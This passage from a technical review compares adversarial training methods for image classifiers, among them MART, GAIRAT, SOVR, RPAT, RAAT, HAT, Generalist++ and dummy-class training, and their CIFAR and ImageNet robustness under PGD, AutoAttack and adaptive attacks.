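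| WideResNet-28-10, MART | 82.78% | 57.47% | 53.21% | 50.89% |

Under PGD, MART is the most robust method on both networks, 2.5 and 3.1 points ahead of adversarial training. It loses this lead under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is almost five points lower. Plain adversarial training therefore has higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy than MART on CIFAR-10, though the difference under AutoAttack is far too small to be meaningful.

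With the larger network, MART improves robust accuracy on harder datasets but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gains 0.7 points under AutoAttack and loses 3.1 on clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, it gains 1.1 and loses 2.2. MART's RobustBench entry has a much higher robust accuracy of 56.29%, but that network was also trained on 500,000 unlabelled images, according to the project's code page.

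Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, traced the problem to small logit margins. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong one. The team plotted the margins of attacked CIFAR-10 training images. With plain adversarial training, the histogram had one peak near zero for hard images and another at large margins for easy ones. With MART and three similar methods, it had a single sharp peak near zero. These methods had lowered the margins of the easy images, which received relatively little weight, without raising those of the hard images.

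Kanai and colleagues ran the parts of AutoAttack separately. Almost all of the weighting methods beat adversarial training under PGD and under APGD with cross-entropy, but not under the worst case across AutoAttack's attacks. Because APGD adjusts its step size automatically, PGD's step size was not the main cause of the gap between the PGD and worst-case results.

The cross-entropy gradient suggests why PGD can fail when margins are small. Suppose an attacked image has a logit of 1.0 for the correct class, 0.8 for the strongest wrong class and 0.3 for each of eight others. The prediction is close to flipping. But the eight weaker classes together have much more probability than the strongest wrong one, so only 17% of the gradient's weight on wrong classes goes to the strongest, and PGD mostly raises the logits of the others. An attack that compares the correct logit with the largest wrong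 one targets the strongest wrong class from the start. This fits the table, where replacing PGD with C&W removes most of MART's lead on both networks.

### GAIRAT and its re-evaluation

MART changes how much the KL penalty counts for each image, while geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) weights the whole adversarial loss. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) observes that even large networks struggle to fit all their adversarial training images. It argues that if capacity is limited, training should devote it to images near the decision boundary.

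GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the steps of a $K$-step PGD attack at which the network still predicts the correct class. If this count is $\kappa$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

and the training program rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 in each batch. The constant $\lambda$ controls how evenly it spreads them, and a very large value gives back ordinary adversarial training. With $\lambda = 0$ and ten steps, an image that is wrong from the start has a weight of almost 1. An image that holds out for five steps has 0.5, one that holds out for eight has 0.002, and one that survives all ten has 0.00005. The last is about 22,000 times smaller than the first, so training nearly ignores the images that the network defends well. To let the boundary settle first, the program weights all images equally for an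 initial period, 30 of 100 epochs in one experiment.

The GAIRAT paper argues against relying on the loss alone to emphasize hard images, even though their losses are already larger. Adversarial training, it argues, teaches the network to avoid large losses under attack, so the size of a loss becomes less useful for identifying which images matter. The paper calls this a blocking effect.

On a WideResNet-32-10, GAIRAT's best checkpoint reached 57.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.96% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was only 1.2 points lower. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and made one change to PGD, multiplying the logits by 10 before the softmax while searching for a perturbation. They then tested the perturbed images on the unmodified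 network.

The next table compares their results with the published PGD figures for networks at the end of training. PGD+ runs 40 steps from each of five random starts. Friendly training, in the middle row, uses weaker attacks on hard images.

| Method | Clean | PGD (20 steps) | PGD, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.62% | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
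| Friendly training | 88.18% | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling the logits weakens the attack on the first two networks but lowers GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD by ten points. Under the strongest attack on each network, GAIRAT's accuracy is 2.8 points lower than that of adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images is also lower.

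Hitaj and colleagues describe the cause as subtle gradient masking. In the ten-class example, where margins are small, multiplying the logits by 10 can help the attack because it raises the strongest wrong class's share of the gradient's weight on wrong classes from 17% to 95%. On a network with large logits, the same multiplication saturates the softmax and the attack stalls. GAIRAT's accuracy barely changed under a 200-step attack with small steps, so more PGD steps would not have revealed the weakness.

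Scaling is still a crude fix because the attacker has to search for a good factor, and stronger attacks find more adversarial examples. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* lists GAIRAT at 37.70% accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18, which is close to a ResNet-18 in size. Plain adversarial training with weight averaging, which averages the network's parameters during training, reaches 49.89% on the same architecture and is almost five points more accurate on clean images.

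GAIRAT's RobustBench entry has 89.36% clean and 59.64% robust accuracy, which seems to contradict these results, but the network used extra training data, which probably explains most of its score. A 2019 entry with the same architecture, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, has 89.69% and 59.53% without GAIRAT's example weighting, at a slightly larger perturbation budget. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method is not equally robust to all attacks, but presents this as a general limit of training against one attack. However, plain adversarial training also uses only PGD, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy much less.

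### Weaker attacks on hard examples

Other methods keep the weights equal and vary the attack. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* proposes friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later. An image near the decision boundary might need only one step and get a small perturbation, while an image that the network keeps classifying correctly gets the full attack. Friendly training therefore weakens the attack on the same images that GAIRAT emphasizes. TRADES and MART can also compute their losses on the early-stopped images.

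The GAIRAT paper also tested friendly training, with five runs per method. At the end of training, friendly training had 1.6 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training and only 0.3 points less accuracy under PGD+. With early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoints, it gained 2.2 points on clean images (89.16% against 86.92%) but lost 5.1 under PGD+ (46.14% against 51.28%). This is still much better than choosing at random between the adversarially trained network and RobustBench's standard one, which would lose about 15 points under PGD+ for the same clean gain.

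Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed instance-adaptive training in 2019, which keeps a separate perturbation budget for each training image. The budget grows if the network withstands a slightly larger attack and shrinks if the network fails at the current one. *MMA Training* (2020), short for max-margin adversarial training, aims to set each image's budget to its margin, the distance to the nearest point where the label changes.

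A misclassified image is already on the wrong side of the boundary, so it has no margin, and max-margin training leaves it largely unperturbed. *A3T* (2022) goes further and generates training samples for misclassified images with a lower loss instead of a higher one, to limit their effect on the boundary. It attributes misclassification to nearby images of other classes, which keep the network from fitting the misclassified ones. According to *A3T*, MART does nearly the opposite and fills the area around a misclassified image with samples of both the true and the predicted class.

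*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* collects AutoAttack results for several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10. The results come from different papers, so training settings vary. MAIL weights examples much as GAIRAT does, but uses the gap between class probabilities instead of a step count. Kanai and colleagues proposed SOVR.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
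|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with weight averaging | 87.66% | 52.65% |
| GAIRAT | 83.00% | 41.80% |
| MAIL | 82.20% | 43.30% |
| Max-margin training | 87.80% | 43.10% |
| SOVR | 85.00% | 53.10% |

Weight averaging treats every image the same, yet it beats GAIRAT and MAIL by wide margins on both clean and robust accuracy. Max-margin training has practically the same clean accuracy as weight averaging, but its robust accuracy is more than nine points lower. Differences in training settings are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

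### Raising the margins of hard examples

SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest loss) is the exception in the table. Kanai and colleagues kept cross-entropy for images with large logit margins and used a different loss for those with small ones:

$$L_{\mathrm{OVR}} = -z_y + \sum_k \log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big).$$

The one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It is never smaller than cross-entropy. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, for example, it is 2.13 and cross-entropy is 0.41. Kanai and colleagues proved that, in a simplified problem where training can move the logits freely, the one-vs-the-rest loss eventually produces margins twice as large as cross-entropy does, whatever constant weight multiplies either loss. Reweighting cross-entropy therefore can't achieve the same effect in that problem, which is their argument against GAIRAT and MAIL.

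Larger margins don't guarantee robustness. Doubling every logit doubles the margin, but it also doubles how fast the logits change with the image, so attacks succeed exactly as often as before. Under Kanai and colleagues' robustness condition, no attack can succeed when the clean margin exceeds $(L_y + \max_k L_k)\,\varepsilon$, where the logit of class $k$ changes by at most $L_k$ per unit of perturbation. Doubling the logits doubles this threshold too. The AutoAttack results are better evidence that SOVR helps. In their experiments, SOVR beat adversarial training, MART, GAIRAT, MAIL and max-margin training, and combining it with TRADES gave the highest robust accuracy.

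SOVR's gain is modest compared with those of simpler techniques. On a PreActResNet-18, SOVR reaches 81.90% clean and 49.40% robust accuracy, while plain adversarial training with weight averaging reaches 83.50% and 49.89%.

### The claim that hard examples are over-learned

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, a 2025 conference paper, disputes the assumption behind all the methods so far, that the network has not learned hard adversarial examples well. It measured the mean squared difference between the logits of clean and perturbed images, for successful and failed attacks separately. When the prediction was wrong, the logits moved further on a standard ResNet-18 under random noise, but less on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD. The paper concludes that adversarial training has already made the network's response to hard images too uniform, and that making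 it more uniform still complicates the decision boundary.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the measurement. An image whose margin falls from 6 to 3 under attack keeps its label, while one whose margin falls from 1 to -0.5 is misclassified, although its margin changed half as much. If hard images have small margins, as Kanai and colleagues found, we would expect small logit changes on failed images. The contrast with the standard network is also hard to interpret, because the experiment changed both the training and the attack.

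The resulting method, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), can be judged separately. It asks the logits to change at a steady rate between the clean image and the attacked one. For a point $\tilde x = x + t(x'-x)$ on the line between them, it adds this penalty to the usual adversarial loss:

$$\lambda\,\left\|\frac{z(\tilde x)-z(x)}{t}-\frac{z(x')-z(\tilde x)}{1-t}\right\|^2,$$

averaged over the logits. The default is the midpoint, $t = 0.5$. Suppose the correct class's logit is 8 on the clean image and 4 on the attacked one. If it is 6 at the midpoint, that logit adds nothing to the penalty. If it is 7, most of the fall comes in the second half, the two rates are −2 and −6, and their squared difference is 16. The penalty is thus indifferent to how far the logits move and discourages only sudden changes along the way. It needs two more forward passes per image, a small cost next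 to a ten-step attack.

The next table shows the effect of adding RPAT to four methods on a ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, averaged over three runs. Consistency training penalizes the model for predicting differently on attacked versions of two random crops of the same image.

| Original method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, with RPAT | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, with RPAT |
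|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.20 / 48.00 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 58.22 / 24.88 |
| TRADES | 79.67 / 47.62 | 80.02 / 47.47 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 57.50 / 25.05 |
| MART | 77.93 / 46.70 | 75.44 / 47.03 | 49.83 / 25.00 | 50.72 / 25.34 |
| Consistency training | 83.42 / 47.72 | 84.12 / 48.98 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 60.33 / 26.31 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose in five of these eight comparisons and in all four on Tiny-ImageNet. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, RPAT gained 1.3 points under AutoAttack and 0.7 points under 20-step PGD. MART and GAIRAT gained more under PGD than under AutoAttack, so RPAT's gain is less likely to come from PGD failing to find adversarial examples.

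RPAT brings smaller gains when added to ReBAT, a stronger baseline from 2023. ReBAT treats training as a contest between the trainer and the attacker, tries to keep the two in balance, and averages the network's weights. On a WideResNet-34-10, adding RPAT raised clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and robust accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. On a PreActResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.63% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.00%. *Robust Alignment*, a later paper by the same lead author, lists RPAT on the PreActResNet-18 at 82.27% and 50.75%, only 0.18 and 0.03 percentage points above ReBAT alone.

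### Robust Alignment

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and defined boundary images as those that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify with a perturbation budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. They then retrained with weaker perturbations on one group of images at a time. Weakening the perturbations on boundary images, even to zero, hardly changed robustness, and a suitably small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening them on the other correctly classified images severely damaged robustness.

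If this holds generally, GAIRAT concentrates its weight on images whose perturbations contribute little. But images that break at a tenth of the budget are probably a small minority, so they might matter little simply because there are few of them. In addition, the baseline trained on misclassified images without perturbing them, as max-margin training does, so the experiment doesn't show how to treat those images, which were the ones that mattered in Zou and colleagues' study.

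Robust Alignment adversarial training (RAAT) builds on this finding. If a perturbation of at most 0.8/255 can fool the network on an image, RAAT trains on that weak perturbation, and otherwise it trains on the full one. Under its loss definition, images that the network already misclassifies also get the weak perturbation.

A second term works with two random crops of the same image, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, and their attacked versions $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$. For a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, it compares

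$$p\big(u\,\dot x' + (1-u)\,\ddot x'\big) \quad\text{with}\quad u\,p(\dot x) + (1-u)\,p(\ddot x),$$

using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. If the network gives the correct class 0.9 on one clean crop and 0.7 on the other, then with $u = 0.5$ it should give 0.8 on the average of the two attacked crops. The term applies only when the network classifies the clean image correctly, which avoids the original objection to TRADES.

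On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RAAT has 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, 0.8 and 1.2 points above adversarial training. Consistency training is a more similar baseline because it also uses two crops of each image, and RAAT's gains over it are 0.3 and 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Consistency training combined with RPAT does better than RAAT on both measures, with 84.12% and 48.98%. On a WideResNet-28-10, RAAT's gains over consistency training are larger on CIFAR-10, at 0.6 and 0.9 points, but on CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy is a point lower and its robustness is practically the same.

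When added to ReBAT on a PreActResNet-18, the method reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 56.92% clean and 28.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Each figure is 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than with ReBAT alone, the largest improvement over that baseline among the methods here.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of RAAT with MART's boosted cross-entropy and weighted KL term, which tests the two together under AutoAttack.

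| Data set and network | RAAT: clean | RAAT: AutoAttack | With MART's terms: clean | With MART's terms: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.69% | 47.94% | 79.70% | 47.50% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.54% | 51.76% | 82.80% | 52.10% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 58.53% | 25.65% | 53.12% | 25.32% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.89% | 27.81% | 58.30% | 28.52% |

MART's terms lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 5.4 points in every row. They slightly reduced robust accuracy on the smaller network and raised it by 0.3 and 0.7 points on the larger one. Under 100-step PGD, however, they raised robust accuracy in all four cases.

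## Adding a separate clean-data signal during training

With the losses described so far, a robust network learns about clean images only from their labels and its own predictions. Some methods add a second source of information, such as a standard network's outputs or the parameters of a network trained only on clean images. These methods still produce a single network, so classifying an image takes little or no extra computation.

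### Excessive margin and helper examples

To withstand perturbations of up to 8/255, a network only needs its decision boundary to lie just beyond that distance from each image. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, define an image's margin along a direction as its distance to the boundary in that direction. According to Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, adversarial training makes this margin needlessly large along some attack directions, which lowers clean accuracy. If the boundary is 20/255 from a frog photograph when 9/255 would be enough, the extra region may contain photographs of deer, which the network will classify as frogs.

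Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), starts with a standard network trained in the usual way. For each image, the training program finds a perturbed version $x'$ as TRADES does and then goes twice as far in the same direction to build the helper example $x + 2(x'-x)$. If the attack raises a colour value from 120 to 128, the helper has 136. The label $\hat y$ of the helper is the class that the standard network assigns to $x'$. As Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) state it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, the loss is

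$$-\log p_y(x) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) - \gamma\log p_{\hat y}\big(x+2(x'-x)\big).$$

The first two terms are the TRADES loss. If the standard network classifies the perturbed frog as a deer, the robust network is trained to keep its prediction at $x'$ but predict "deer" at the helper, which pushes the boundary to a point between $x'$ and the helper. If the standard network still classifies the image as a frog, the helper keeps the correct label, which widens the margin. The method therefore reduces the margin only where the standard network also misclassifies the perturbed image. Training updates only the robust network, and the standard one isn't needed afterwards.

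On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with HAT and no extra data has 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues trained the same architecture with TRADES and got almost the same robust accuracy, but their clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower. Part of that gap may come from the trade-off weight $\beta$, because a lower $\beta$ raises clean accuracy by itself. Pang and colleagues used 6, while the example command for this architecture on HAT's code page, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, sets $\beta$ to 2.5.

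Yang and colleagues compared HAT with other methods on a WideResNet-34-10, running each method three times. The last row shows their own method, which multiplies the TRADES penalty by $2(1-p_y(x'))$ and slightly softens the labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 53.98% | 62.20% | 28.66% |
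| TRADES | 85.86% | 54.31% | 62.23% | 29.07% |
| HAT | 86.98% | 54.63% | 60.42% | 29.42% |
| Weighted TRADES penalty | 87.65% | 55.15% | 62.38% | 30.42% |

On CIFAR-10, HAT beats TRADES by 1.1 points on clean images and 0.3 under attack. On CIFAR-100, it gains about as much robustness but loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy, which the helpers are meant to improve. The weighted penalty does better on all four measures without a second network. Yang and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, but these results give little evidence that a TRADES-like loss needs the standard network's labels.

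### A clean network's logits as a guide

A label names only one class, whereas logits also show how the other classes compare. A standard network might give a frog photograph logits of 8 for "frog", 5 for "deer" and −2 for "truck", which places the image much nearer to the deer than to the trucks. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, pass this information to the robust network. Write $z^c$ and $p^c$ for the logits and probabilities of a clean network and $z^r$ for the logits of the robust one. The basic loss is

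$$-\log p^c_y(x) + \mu\,\|z^r(x') - z^c(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\mu$ is a constant weight. The robust network sees the attacked image and has to reproduce the logits that the clean network gives for the original. TRADES also pulls an attacked prediction towards a clean one, but both come from the same network, which can satisfy the penalty by making all its predictions less confident. Here the target comes from a network whose main task is to classify clean images.

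Both networks train together, so the clean network's boundary can adapt to what the robust network can copy. Only the robust network is used at test time. The loss can also include the TRADES penalty on the robust network's own predictions.

RobustBench lists a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way at 88.22% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 52.86% accuracy under AutoAttack. The original TRADES network, with the same architecture and perturbation budget (0.031), has 3.3 points less clean accuracy and 0.2 points more robust accuracy. Adversarial training with Pang and colleagues' tuned settings gives 0.8 points less clean accuracy and 0.9 points less robust accuracy than the first network.

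The clean signal has a larger effect on CIFAR-100, where the leaderboard lists two versions with this architecture. Without the TRADES penalty, the network has 70.25% clean and 27.16% robust accuracy. With the penalty at a weight of 6, it has 60.64% and 29.33%. The version without the penalty is eight points more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues and only 1.5 points less robust. Choosing randomly between that network and any standard one would lose several points of robust accuracy for the same clean gain.

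Liang and colleagues use a different teacher, a network adversarially trained at the smaller perturbation budget of 6/255. They reason that a weakly robust network keeps more of the standard boundary than a strongly robust one. The student learns to match the teacher's logits on clean images and is trained with MART's boosted cross-entropy on attacked ones. To reduce excessive margin directly, they also set the perturbation budget to zero for misclassified images and use one of three budgets for the rest, depending on their margins.

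### Training on blended images

Interpolated adversarial training needs no second network. It uses mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. The blended image is $u x_i + (1-u)x_j$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $u = 0.7$, a frog blended with a truck gets the label "70% frog, 30% truck". Mixup encourages predictions to change gradually between images and often improves ordinary classifiers.

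Lamb, Verma and colleagues introduced interpolated adversarial training in 2019. For each batch, the training program computes one mixup loss on the clean images and another on adversarially perturbed versions of them, then updates the network with the average of the two. On CIFAR-10, they reported a clean error of 4.43% for ordinary training, 12.32% for adversarial training and 6.45% for their method, with no loss of robustness compared with adversarial training. By these figures, the method removed about three quarters of the clean error that adversarial training added. However, AutoAttack did not exist yet, so they could not use it to check the robustness result.

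*Generalist++* later tested the methods using their public code. The table shows its results for a WideResNet-32-10. The method in the middle row is interpolated training without mixup, which averages the ordinary losses on clean and perturbed images.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | PGD (20 steps) | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | PGD (20 steps) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.32% | 49.01% | 46.11% | 57.74% | 29.07% | 25.64% |
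| Average of clean and adversarial loss | 89.27% | 48.95% | 44.81% | 63.75% | 26.11% | 22.98% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 88.04% | 48.85% | 42.23% | 63.21% | 23.16% | 18.89% |

On CIFAR-10, the three methods' accuracies are within 0.2 points of each other under PGD, which would have seemed to support the original claim of unchanged robustness. Under AutoAttack, they differ by up to 3.9 points. The gain in clean accuracy is also only 0.7 points, compared with the 5.9 that Lamb and colleagues reported, though the architecture and training settings may differ from theirs.

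Mixup seems to lower accuracy in this test. Training on the plain average of the two losses gives higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy than interpolated training on both data sets, and again with a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, choosing at random between the adversarially trained network and RobustBench's standard one would give about 41.7% robust accuracy at interpolated training's clean accuracy, almost as much as interpolated training achieves. The plain average has nearly 11 points more robust accuracy than random choice would give at the same clean accuracy.

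### Two learners that share their weights

Averaging two losses makes one set of parameters follow two gradients that may point in different directions. *Generalist++*, which extends a 2023 conference paper, gives each loss its own network. One learner trains only on perturbed images and the other only on clean ones, with the same architecture but separate learning rates and, if useful, separate optimizers. After every update, a third set of parameters, the global learner, moves slightly towards a weighted average of the two:

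$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_r + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_c\big).$$

Here $\theta_r$ and $\theta_c$ are the parameters of the robust and clean learners, and $\gamma$ follows a schedule during training. With a factor of 0.999, the global learner averages over roughly the last thousand updates. The two learners train independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, the algorithm copies the global parameters back into both learners every few epochs, and they continue training from there. Only the global learner is used at test time. The clean learner adds little computation to adversarial training, so the main overhead is memory for three sets of parameters.

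A mixed classifier averages the outputs of two classifiers. This works for any two classifiers with the same classes, but both have to run on every image. Averaging weights instead produces a single new network, which may compute something quite different from either original.

A tiny network shows how badly this can go. It has one input $x$ and two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, written $[\cdot]_+$. The network

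$$1\cdot[1\cdot x]_+ + (-1)\cdot[-1\cdot x]_+$$

returns $x$ for every input. Swapping the two hidden units changes the order of the weights but not the function:

$$(-1)\cdot[-1\cdot x]_+ + 1\cdot[1\cdot x]_+ .$$

The average of the two outputs is still $x$. But if we average the weights position by position, each 1 is paired with a −1, so all four weights become 0 and the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

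The problem disappears if the two sets of parameters are close together. For a smooth function $f$ of the parameters,

$$f\big(\gamma\theta_r+(1-\gamma)\theta_c\big) = \gamma f(\theta_r) + (1-\gamma) f(\theta_c) + O\big(\|\theta_r-\theta_c\|^2\big),$$

so a small distance makes the averaged network's logits nearly equal to the average of the learners' logits. Copying the global parameters back keeps the distance small.

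A theorem in *Generalist++* has a similar distance term. It concerns stability, meaning how little the loss on a test image changes if one training image is different. The global learner's instability is at most the weighted average of the learners' instabilities plus a constant times

$$\sum_a \gamma_a\,\|\theta_a - \bar\theta\|^2,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the previous global learner and $\gamma_a$ is the weight of learner $a$. The theorem does not predict how accurate or robust the average will be. A separate bound on the expected error assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

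*Generalist++* tested how often to share, using a version with a third learner for $\ell_2$ perturbations. Sharing after every epoch gave higher robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but lower clean accuracy, because the clean learner had no time to specialize. Sharing every seven epochs was slightly worse than every five, the interval the paper adopted.

The next table compares the two-learner version with adversarial training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. For ImageNet, the budget is 4/255 and the test used 5,000 images.

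| Data set and network | Adversarial training | Two learners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32 / 44.37 | 89.09 / 46.07 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32 / 46.11 | 91.03 / 52.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10 / 23.87 | 62.97 / 23.96 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.74 / 25.64 | 66.66 / 26.86 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02 / 34.96 | 65.48 / 35.88 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46 / 38.14 | 68.92 / 39.60 |

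Clean and robust accuracy both rise in every row. Judging from the percentages alone, each ImageNet gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. The CIFAR gains are clearer, but the CIFAR-10 baselines are weak. On a similar WideResNet, Pang and colleagues' adversarial training achieved almost six points higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the baseline here.

The global learner also averages parameters over time, which adversarial training can do without a clean learner. The two-learner method scores 3.4 points higher on clean images than the weight-averaged WideResNet-34-10 in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, but only 0.3 points higher under attack. Most of the robust gain in the table may therefore come from averaging over time, and most of the clean gain from the clean learner.

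On a small network, ResNet-18, the two learners are 5.6 points better on clean images and 3.8 points worse under attack than weight-averaged adversarial training on a PreActResNet-18. The loss is small for that gain, since choosing at random between that baseline and RobustBench's standard network would lose about 25 points of robust accuracy for the same clean gain. An obvious missing control is a single network trained on the average of both losses, with the same averaging over time, which would show whether the learners need to be separate.

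### Dummy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, question whether a clean image and its attacked version should share a label during training. They trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different methods and attacked each with ten-step PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. They concluded that requiring a shared label is too demanding. But the overlap fits equally well with the simpler explanation that some photographs are hard for any network of that size.

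Their method, DUCAT, doubles the number of outputs. Each of the $C$ original classes gets a dummy class, so if "frog" is output 7 of 10, "dummy frog" might be output 17 of 20. With the default settings, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[0.75\log p_y(x) + 0.25\log p_{y+C}(x)\big] - \tfrac12\log p_{y+C}(x').$$

The training target for a clean frog image is 75% "frog" and 25% "dummy frog", while the target for an attacked frog image is 100% "dummy frog". On CIFAR-10, the new loss applies only from epoch 105 of 130, after ordinary adversarial training, and it updates the whole network. The network keeps its dummy outputs at test time, and a final step outside the network replaces any predicted dummy class with its original, so "dummy frog" becomes "frog".

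The 25% share matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues labeled clean images 100% "frog", accuracy was very high on clean images and under ten-step PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack, because the network had learned to recognize the perturbations of one attack.

With the softer labels, adding DUCAT to adversarial training of a ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.9 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 14 points and robust accuracy hardly changed. Only the combination with TRADES was disappointing. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points and its robust accuracy rose by 0.6.

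#### Attacks on the mapping

An attack designed only to lower the score of "frog" can succeed by moving the image into "dummy frog", but the final step then maps "dummy frog" back to "frog". A meaningful attack has to push the image out of both classes, and Wang and colleagues did not run one. Their threat model gives the attacker the architecture, parameters and gradients, including the doubled output layer, but not the mapping from dummy to original classes. They argue that the mapping is not part of the network and that a defender could shuffle the order of the dummy classes.

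Shuffling would hide very little, because the network is trained to give 25% of a clean image's probability to its dummy class. A few clean photographs of each class should be enough to reveal the pairs.

Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to avoid the matching dummy class. They ran ten-step PGD towards one randomly chosen wrong class per image and found it weaker than the untargeted attack. But a single random target makes a weak attack on any network. Plain adversarial training scored 73.02% under it, compared with 51.81% under untargeted PGD. The dummy-class network scored 70.23% when the targets were original classes. It led plain adversarial training by 13 points under the untargeted attack but trailed it by almost three under the targeted one, an early sign that the lead depended on attacks ending up in the dummy class.

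Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built the missing attack. It counts an image as broken only if some other output exceeds both the true class and its dummy:

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+C}) < \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+C\}} z_i .$$

To get there, it raises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for each class:

$$w\,L(\tilde z, y) + (1-w)\,L(\tilde z, y+C), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+C})}}.$$

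The scaled logits $\tilde z$ are the logits divided by the gap between the two largest, which prevents the softmax from saturating. The weight $w$ focuses most of the attack on whichever of the two classes is ahead. With $c = 2$, close to the best value they found for the network based on adversarial training, a lead of 1 for "frog" gives it a weight of 0.88. When the two logits are equal, the two losses count equally. Without this smooth weighting, the attack would switch abruptly between the two classes, which made it weaker in their tests.

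The table shows the networks before and after adding dummy classes. The last column shows results under the stronger version of the attack, which also tries specific target classes and takes 1,000 steps. The original results come from Wang and colleagues.

| Data set and original method | Original: clean | Original: AutoAttack | Dummy classes: clean | Dummy classes: AutoAttack | Dummy classes: adaptive attack |
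|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 83.42% | 47.72% | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 56.56% | 25.02% | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 49.83% | 25.00% | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency training | 58.53% | 25.39% | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

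Every apparent gain in robustness becomes a loss of 7 to 17 points compared with the original network. The attack also needs little computation. On the first network in the table, the simpler 100-step version found more adversarial examples in its first three steps than AutoAttack did in its full run. Yu and colleagues did not test the combination with TRADES, which had gained the least.

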